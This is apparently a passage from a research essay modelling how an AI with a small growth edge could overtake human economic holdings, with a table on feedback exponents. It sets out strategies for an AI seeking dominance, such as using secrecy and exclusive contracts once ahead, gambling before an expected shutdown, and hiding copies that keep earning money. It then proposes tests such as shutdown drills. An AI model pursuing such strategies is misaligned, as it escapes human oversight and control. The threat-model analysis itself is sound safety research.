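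For other values of γ above 1, under the earlier rule for large holdings, the AI is the likely winner only if r is greater than 100^(γ−1). With a 5% edge, this requires γ to be below about 1.011. The table shows how the feedback exponent affects an AI that has a 5% edge but starts 100-fold behind.

| Feedback exponent γ | Growth in people's holdings before the AI draws level | AI's long-run share |
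|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 361-fold | 52% |
| 0.9 | 1.7 billion-fold | 62% |
| 1 | 10⁴⁰-fold | Tends to 100% |
| 1.1 | It almost never draws level | Almost always tends to 0% |

An AI that seeks to dominate should therefore prefer weak feedback while it is behind and strong feedback once it is ahead. It might begin in markets where buyers judge each product on its merits, then use secrecy or exclusive contracts after overtaking its rivals. While people hold the lead, they have the opposite interest and make most of the rules.

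An AI that expects people to shut it down soon might prefer an immediate gamble to gaining ground slowly, as might one whose rivals are multiplying fast.

### Evidence that would change the argument

Researchers could measure the AI's edge by comparing AI-run firms with human-run firms that have the same capital and AI tools. If the AI-run firms repeatedly grew twice as fast, a hundredfold deficit would be a much weaker safeguard. If the human-run firms kept pace, a takeover through ordinary competition would look unlikely, even if AI outperformed unaided people at most tasks.

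A small edge can take an AI from far behind to dominance only if feedback is close to proportional. Giving extra capital to randomly chosen AI-run firms would show how strong the feedback is.

The argument would also be stronger if copies of newer models made largely independent mistakes on important decisions, such as investments or negotiations. Higher average accuracy would not show this, because the copies could still fail together on the hardest cases.

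Operators could test whether people can withdraw an AI's access by running drills in which one team hides copies of the AI and another tries to find and disable them. If the searchers often failed, or the hidden copies kept earning money, human resistance would be less of an obstacle to the AI. The argument would be weaker if operators reliably shut the copies down and tightened their controls as AI systems gained more resources.
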